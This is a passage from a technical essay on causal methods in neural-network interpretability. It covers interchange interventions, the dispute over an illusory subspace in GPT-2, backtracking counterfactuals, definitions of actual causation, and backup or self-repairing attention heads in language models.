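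Their remedy adds a penalty to the search for a rotation. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the variable values the swap should produce, and penalise the distance between the edited activations and that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, rotations trained only on the penalty gave a distance of 0.007 and an accuracy of 99.9%, compared with 0.032 and 99.7% for rotations trained only on the outputs.

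The penalty also helped when they trained a rotation on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, those with larger departures in training had lower accuracy on the new classes, and differences in departure accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. The runs used different training objectives, which may explain part of this link.

Grant and colleagues call the method a first step, because it reduces harmless departures along with harmful ones and can't guarantee that no hidden route remains. The method's target can also be a state that no input produces. For example, if the variable is the absolute difference Y, the states (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have the value 2, and the target is their average, (1, 1).

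### A dispute about a direction in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described the problem of hidden routes for swaps along a single direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

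A researcher can also patch along the direction in which the first two units rise together, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit. The first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which can affect the output.

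Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, again with sentences about Mary and John. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send later heads a signal about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction with this signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and in that layer's MLP, a block of neurons that adds its output to the stream. The earlier work had found this MLP unimportant for the task. The MLP turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations are disconnected.

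The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

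In the residual stream, where "disconnected" means unread by the three heads that copy the name, all three patches work. In the MLP, the effect mostly disappears when the disconnected part is left out, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction doesn't carry the signal in normal runs and that the patch creates a new route. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the MLP random weights.

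Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction fail. In the three-unit network, raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the third unit's direction has a disconnected part. With that part removed, patching from 5 into 1 raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. By the same calculation, the misleading direction would keep two fifths of the full effect, more than the genuine one.

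Wu and colleagues add that Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales the remaining direction to length 1, and they expect this to make the genuine direction look even worse. In this network, rescaling instead restores the full effect for both directions, so the test still can't tell them apart. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the directions artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. They argue that no rotation can do this in GPT-2 without mixing the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream.

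Wu and colleagues also object that there was little to explain. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts usually contribute to a signal, so three parts of this strength would together reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues answer that measuring an effect as a percentage of the model's preference for the correct name can mislead, because lowering that name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% removes half of the preference but doesn't change the answer.

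The two groups largely agree on what the patch does, but disagree on whether to call it an illusion. Wu and colleagues see its effect as a fact about the network's distributed representations, which is reasonable if the claim is only that this edit changes the output. If the claim is that the MLP normally carries the signal, the evidence favours Makelov and colleagues. Patching also succeeds with random weights, where training could not have put the signal in the MLP. This makes it unconvincing that the direction is one of two whose effects normally cancel, although that would also explain why replacing the whole MLP fails.

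### True answers to another question

"If H1 were 2 and H2 were 3, Y would be 5" is true of the program even though no input produces those values, because a computer that stores 2 and 3 in the two neurons outputs Y = 5 every time. This is a reason to reject the objection that statements about unreachable states are meaningless because there is no fact about what the network does in a situation that never arises. The statement is misleading only if someone takes it as an answer to "What does the network do when the second input is larger by 3?", to which the answer is 3.

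Geiger, Harding and Icard contrast Woodward's standard, which allows interventions that are possible in principle, with Holland's, which allows only those an experimenter can carry out in practice. Neither standard excludes the state (2, 3), because anyone with the code can produce it. Excluding it requires a standard based on what the network can do rather than what the experimenter can do, namely that some input leads the network to that state.

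The dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' small network is a cause of the output by Woodward's standard, because setting it to 2 adds 4 to the output. Under the stricter requirement it isn't a cause, because its value is 0 on every input. Both verdicts are useful, because the unit explains none of the differences between the network's ordinary outputs but matters to anyone who plans to edit the network. It would also begin to affect ordinary outputs if further training gave it an input.

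The stricter requirement is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can list all the states that prompts can produce. Researchers compare edited activations with those from a sample of prompts, so a state described as "outside the normal range" is usually one unlike any in the sample. An unusual prompt might still produce it. A safety researcher might particularly want to know about a dormant route that such a prompt could open.

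### Changing the input instead

Another way to stay among reachable states is to use a backtracking counterfactual, which keeps the equations and changes the exogenous variables so that the variable of interest takes the desired value. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalizes this for structural causal models.

Suppose the input was (3, 1), and we ask what would have happened if H2 had been 3. A hard intervention gives the state (2, 3) and Y = 5. A backtracking counterfactual requires an input whose second number exceeds the first by 3. Every such input gives H1 = 0, so Y would have been 3 and Z would have been −3.

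The answer often also depends on which input we choose. In the network with the third neuron, changing only the second input gives (3, 6), and that neuron's activation becomes 9. The smallest overall change gives (0.5, 3.5), and the activation stays at 4. To handle this, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution over alternative exogenous values given the actual ones, usually one that favours small changes. They infer the actual values from what happened, keep the alternatives that make the supposition true, and average the results. The distribution is a further assumption, much like the noise model for sampled tokens. For prompts, we would have to decide which rewordings count as small changes.

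The backtracking method gives no answer for what would have happened if H1 had been 2 and H2 had been 3, because no input produces both values. This is an advantage for someone who wants to understand normal behaviour, since a hard intervention returns Y = 5 with no indication that these values never occur together.

However, backtracking counterfactuals, like probes, can't show which variables influence which. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models with different arrows give the same backtracking answers if they always produce the same values from the same exogenous variables. In the earlier example, the output is W = H1, and the only possible inputs are (3, 1) and (1, 3). On (1, 3), W is 0. If H2 had been 0, the input would have been (3, 1), so W would have been 2, even though H2 doesn't influence W.

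Woodward, quoted by von Kügelgen and colleagues, accepts both kinds as "just different, with different truth conditions". Which kind to use depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to steer or edit a model needs to know the result of that exact edit, so a hard intervention is right even if it produces an unreachable state. They should test the edit in many contexts, because it could have effects like the one that appeared above 0.75. A successful edit doesn't show where the model stores the information. Makelov and colleagues found that a well-known method for changing a single fact closely resembles a patch along one direction that relies on disconnected activity. This would explain why such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

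To predict what an unedited model will do on new inputs, we need to change its inputs, since nothing else about it will change. Interventions can still suggest which input changes to try. For example, if Y depends only on S, we can predict that adding 10 to both inputs will not change Y.

To explain normal behaviour, researchers need to change the input to see which activations vary with a feature of the prompt, and swap those activations to see whether later layers use them. The swap is most informative if it leaves the network in a state that some input produces. When that isn't possible, a second swap that replaces the whole activation at the same place is a useful check, as it was for the MLP in GPT-2.

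## Why a part can matter although removing it changes nothing

Even an edit that leaves a network in a normal state can mislead. A part may have produced an output although removing it changes nothing, because another part takes over. The smallest example has three variables:

- A = 1
- B = 1 − A
- Y = max(A, B)

In the normal run, A is 1, B is 0 and Y is 1. Setting A to 0 switches B on, so Y stays at 1. But B was 0 in the normal run, so Y got its value from A. If we set A to 0 while holding B at its normal value of 0, Y falls to 0, which shows the dependence.

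B is a backup for A. In overdetermination, by contrast, two parts are active at once and each is enough by itself to produce the effect. Changing the second equation to B = 1 gives an example. The table shows Y in both cases.

| | Backup (B = 1 − A) | Overdetermination (B = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal run | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 0, B held at its actual value | 0 | 1 |

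Removing A, B or both gives the same results in the two cases. Holding B at its actual value tells them apart.

### From equations to actual causes

The equations predict every row of the table, but they don't determine whether A caused Y on this occasion. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) point out in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that equations describe the results of possible interventions, regardless of what happened. An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion, so to identify one we also need the values the variables actually took and a definition of actual causation.

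The simplest definition is counterfactual dependence: A caused Y if Y would have been different had A been different. Courts use this as the "but-for" test, and it fails in both columns of the table. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed looking for dependence while some other variables stay fixed. In the version that Halpern (2015) gives in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, a set of variables X with the values x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

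1. X had the values x, and the outcome occurred.
2. For some choice of other variables, holding them at their actual values and changing X would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

A meets these conditions in the backup case. In the overdetermined case, neither A nor B meets them alone, because when either is set to 0, the other keeps Y at 1. The cause is A and B together, and each is a part of it. An earlier version of the definition, from 2005, also allowed holding variables at values other than their actual ones. Under that version, A and B are each a cause, because one can hold B at 0 while testing A, and vice versa.

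All versions of the definition agree on causes that pass the but-for test. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that one definition is right, and aims only to show that a definition is useful. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses the 2015 version to explain individual predictions.

### One switch or two tracks

Whether a part counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If the model includes only who throws and whether the bottle shatters, the two throws play identical roles. Halpern and Hitchcock add a variable for each rock hitting the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's does not, so we can hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0, and the shattering then depends on Suzy's throw. Holding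 variables at their actual values never makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model can separate a cause from its backup only if some variable takes different values depending on which of them produced the effect.

Adding variables to a model can also make something count as a cause when it didn't before. Suppose a railway switch sends a train along the left or the right track, and the tracks join again before the station. In a model with one variable for the switch, the train arrives either way, so the switch position is not a cause of its arrival. A second model adds a variable for each track. If the train took the left track, and we hold the right track at "empty" and turn the switch, the train is on neither track and doesn't arrive, so in this model the switch position is a cause of its arrival.

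The two-neuron network avoids a possible objection to the railway example, namely that a train has to be somewhere, so the two tracks break Woodward's rule that variables should be independently settable. Let the network's second input be 1. If the first input is 2, H1 is 1 and H2 is 0. If the first input is 0, these values are reversed. Y is 1 both times, so the first input works like the railway switch. If we hold H2 at 0 and change the first input from 2 to 0, both neurons are at 0 and Y falls to 0, a normal state that the input (1, 1) also produces.

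By Halpern's definition, the first input being 2 is therefore an actual cause of Y = 1 if the variables are the neurons. It is not an actual cause if the same layer is described by the sum S and the difference D, because Y equals S and S is 1 for both inputs, so holding D fixed makes no difference.

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, think that a switch should never count as a cause, because it only reroutes an outcome that would happen anyway. They let us hold a variable fixed only if changing the candidate cause would not change that variable. In one of their examples, a switch (A) turns on a light (Y) directly and also controls a relay (B), which turns on the light whenever the switch is off. This example has the same equations as the backup case above. Because B changes with A, their rule doesn't let us hold B fixed, so A is not a cause of Y.

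So the same three equations describe both a cause with a backup and a switch that makes no difference, and the definitions give different verdicts on both. Lee and Bareinboim say that extra variables can separate the two, as they do in the rock example, but that a backup still has the structure of a switch if it never starts because it responds directly to the main cause. Backups in language models may well be like this. Halpern's verdict seems more useful for finding which part supplied the answer on a given run, since the equation for Y received a 1 from A and a 0 from B.

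### Dependence that does not pass along a chain

Mueller argued in 2024 that interpretability researchers had adopted counterfactual dependence as their test of causation without allowing for two known problems. Tests that remove a single part miss redundant causes, and dependence is not transitive, so C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A.

Mueller's example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and lives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and lived because of ducking, but would also have lived without the boulder. Halpern's definition also implies that the boulder didn't cause the survival, since the hiker still lives if we hold the ducking fixed and remove the boulder. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl accept that actual causation as they define it is not transitive either.

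The two-neuron network behaves similarly when its first input acts as a switch. H1 depends on the first input. Y depends on H1, since setting H1 to 0 lowers Y to 0. But changing the first input from 2 to 0 leaves Y at 1.

Mueller reports two sets of conditions from Halpern that guarantee transitivity. In the first, one value of A leads to a value of B that is enough to fix C. A second value of A leads to another value of B, and those two together give a different C. The second set is simpler:

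- For every value B can take, some value of A produces it.
- B lies on every causal path from A to C.

Neurons in a large network rarely meet either set of conditions. Many neurons feed into B, so A alone can rarely determine its value. Many paths from A to C also bypass B. One layer of n neurons between A and C gives n paths, and k such layers give n to the power k, so three layers of 100 neurons give a million paths.

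Mueller suggests that chains would be transitive if B were the whole residual vector, through which all information has to pass. That choice of B meets the second condition but not necessarily the first. In the two-neuron network, everything passes through the hidden layer, and Y depends on that layer because setting it to (0, 0) changes Y. But while the first input is limited to 0 and 2, it can't produce (0, 0), and Y does not depend on that input.

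Non-transitivity is a problem for searches that keep a part only if it affects the final output. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues had searched the model for the sparse features that make it continue a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. One feature in layer 3 seemed to represent succession in general, but the graph from their search had no arrows leading into that feature, so the graph didn't show how the network computes it.

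Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer. The new graph had a chain of features that respond to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers in any order, then to increasing sequences. A second chain led from commas in general to commas in lists of numbers. This suggests that the feature mostly concerns numerical succession. The case shows what an output-based search can leave out, but Mueller labelled the features by hand and studied only one target, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

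Tracing local dependence in this way also brought less relevant features into the new graph, such as those for a citation format that happened to be common in the data. Repeating the search for every feature soon makes the graph too large to understand. Each arrow describes only one step, so a path through the graph is not evidence that its first feature affects the answer.

### Backups and suppression in language models

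In the same paper, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown exact overdetermination in a large language model. Several parts usually contribute to an effect, so removing one has at least a small, measurable result. Researchers already knew of backups, which they called "self-repair" or the "Hydra effect", and have since measured them in more detail.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2 small on sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads play a large part in producing the correct name. Removing them lowered the model's margin, the score of the correct name minus that of the other name, only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. With the three heads removed and the backups held at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together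 did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Mueller had written that removing one part at a time would find the main part in such a case and miss only the backup. That is true here because the backups compensated only partly. With a perfect backup, as in the equations at the start, single removals miss both parts. Gong and colleagues prove that testing one part at a time in the intact network can't always distinguish a fully dormant backup from a part that does nothing.

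Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, made similar measurements in six Pythia models on the same kind of sentence. They removed heads whose direct contribution to the margin was about 0.8. They then repeated the removal while fixing the compensating heads at their normal outputs. They first fixed only the backup heads, then also the "copy-suppression" heads, which lower the score of the name the model is about to give.

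| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppression held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

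In the three smallest models, removing the heads slightly raised the margin, so a researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that these heads don't help. In the smallest model, most of the compensation came from the copy-suppression heads, which subtracted less because they had less of a signal to suppress. The larger models lost more of the margin, so results about redundancy in a small model may not hold for a large one.

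Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these core neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much other parts contributed to the verdict. For most parts, the contribution was close to a straight line:

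contribution = own + γλ.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 parts and found that the slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, and negative for 52. A part with a negative slope contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at intermediate ones fairly well. The equation B = 1 − A has the same pattern, with a slope of −1 with respect to A, and removing A doesn't change the equation. On this account, no emergency mechanism switches on. However, the study covered one task and selected parts whose most promoted or suppressed tokens include words like "true" or "false", so the proportions may be different elsewhere.

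How much redundancy researchers find also depends on what they count as an effect. In models that answer questions about images, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines the heads that favour an answer from general knowledge over what the image shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing the whole group of 21 heads changed some answers, and 85.5% of those answers stayed the same whichever single head the researchers removed. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. But removing a single head shifted the margin by 0.2 to 1.7. These heads therefore look redundant if researchers record only the final answer, even though their effects on the margin look like those of ordinary partial causes.

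*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes looking for backups by removing the circuit for a concept and running the same circuit search again on the rest of the network. In four models, the second search found no strong, compact replacement, though it could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

### What it takes to find redundant parts

The most direct remedy is to remove several parts at once, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one part at a time to the set being removed and keeps the one with the largest effect. With exact overdetermination, though, every first step has an effect of zero, so the search cannot distinguish A from an irrelevant part at that step.

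Gong and colleagues reduce the computation needed, but their method requires identifying the three main heads first. They remove these heads and rank the others by how much more each one matters than before, which takes about two runs per head. This ranking scored 0.94 at picking out the eight known backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.67.

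Mueller also recommends activating parts in runs where they are inactive. If A and B are both 0 in the overdetermined case, setting either to 1 raises Y to 1, so testing each one separately finds both causes. This only doubles the number of tests, but it doesn't help in the backup case, where Y is 1 whatever the value of A, and it misses parts that only have an effect together.

Holding backups fixed requires knowing which parts to hold. With k candidates there are 2^k choices, and applying Halpern's definition means checking whether any of them works. Lee and Bareinboim timed programs on small random models with binary variables. The program for Halpern's definition exceeded its ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. Their own program typically took under a second for 20 variables if each had at most three parents, but a neuron in a language model usually has thousands of parents.

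In practice, researchers hold only the parts that responded most, and the parts left free can still affect the result. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the margin fell by 1.77 with both kinds of head held. That is twice the direct contribution of the removed heads, so the fall can't measure that contribution alone. Holding heads at their normal outputs after removing others can also create a combination of outputs that no input produces.

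Variables missing from the model can also mask a direct effect. In *Direct Cause*, Eberhardt constructs two systems with three observed variables and two hidden ones. x directly affects z in only one of them, but every hard intervention on the observed variables gives the same results in both. The example requires very particular probabilities, and every variable in a network can be observed. Still, a researcher whose model includes only attention heads can't hold the other parts fixed without first adding them to the model.

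### A fault in the test or in the model

The equations correctly predict what happens in all these examples, including when we remove several parts at once. Under interventionism, A is a cause of Y in both columns of the first table, because changing A changes Y if we hold B at 0. So it is a mistake to conclude that A is not a cause just because removing it alone changes nothing.

Structural causal models make the problem of redundancy precise more than they create it. Researchers can use them to work out which further experiment would distinguish a backup from an overdetermining cause, and to describe a network "repairing itself" with equations that stay the same throughout. The models' main limitation is in assigning responsibility for a single output. The equations don't determine whether to use Halpern's definition or Lee and Bareinboim's, and changing the variables from neurons to S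 and D can reverse the conclusion.

To find out which part supplied the answer on one run, a researcher should hold the backups fixed. To stop a behaviour, the researcher must remove the backups as well as the main part, and a test that removes only the main part will show whether any backups remain. To shrink the network, the researcher can delete either of two redundant parts, but deleting both because each looked useless when tested alone would destroy the behaviour.
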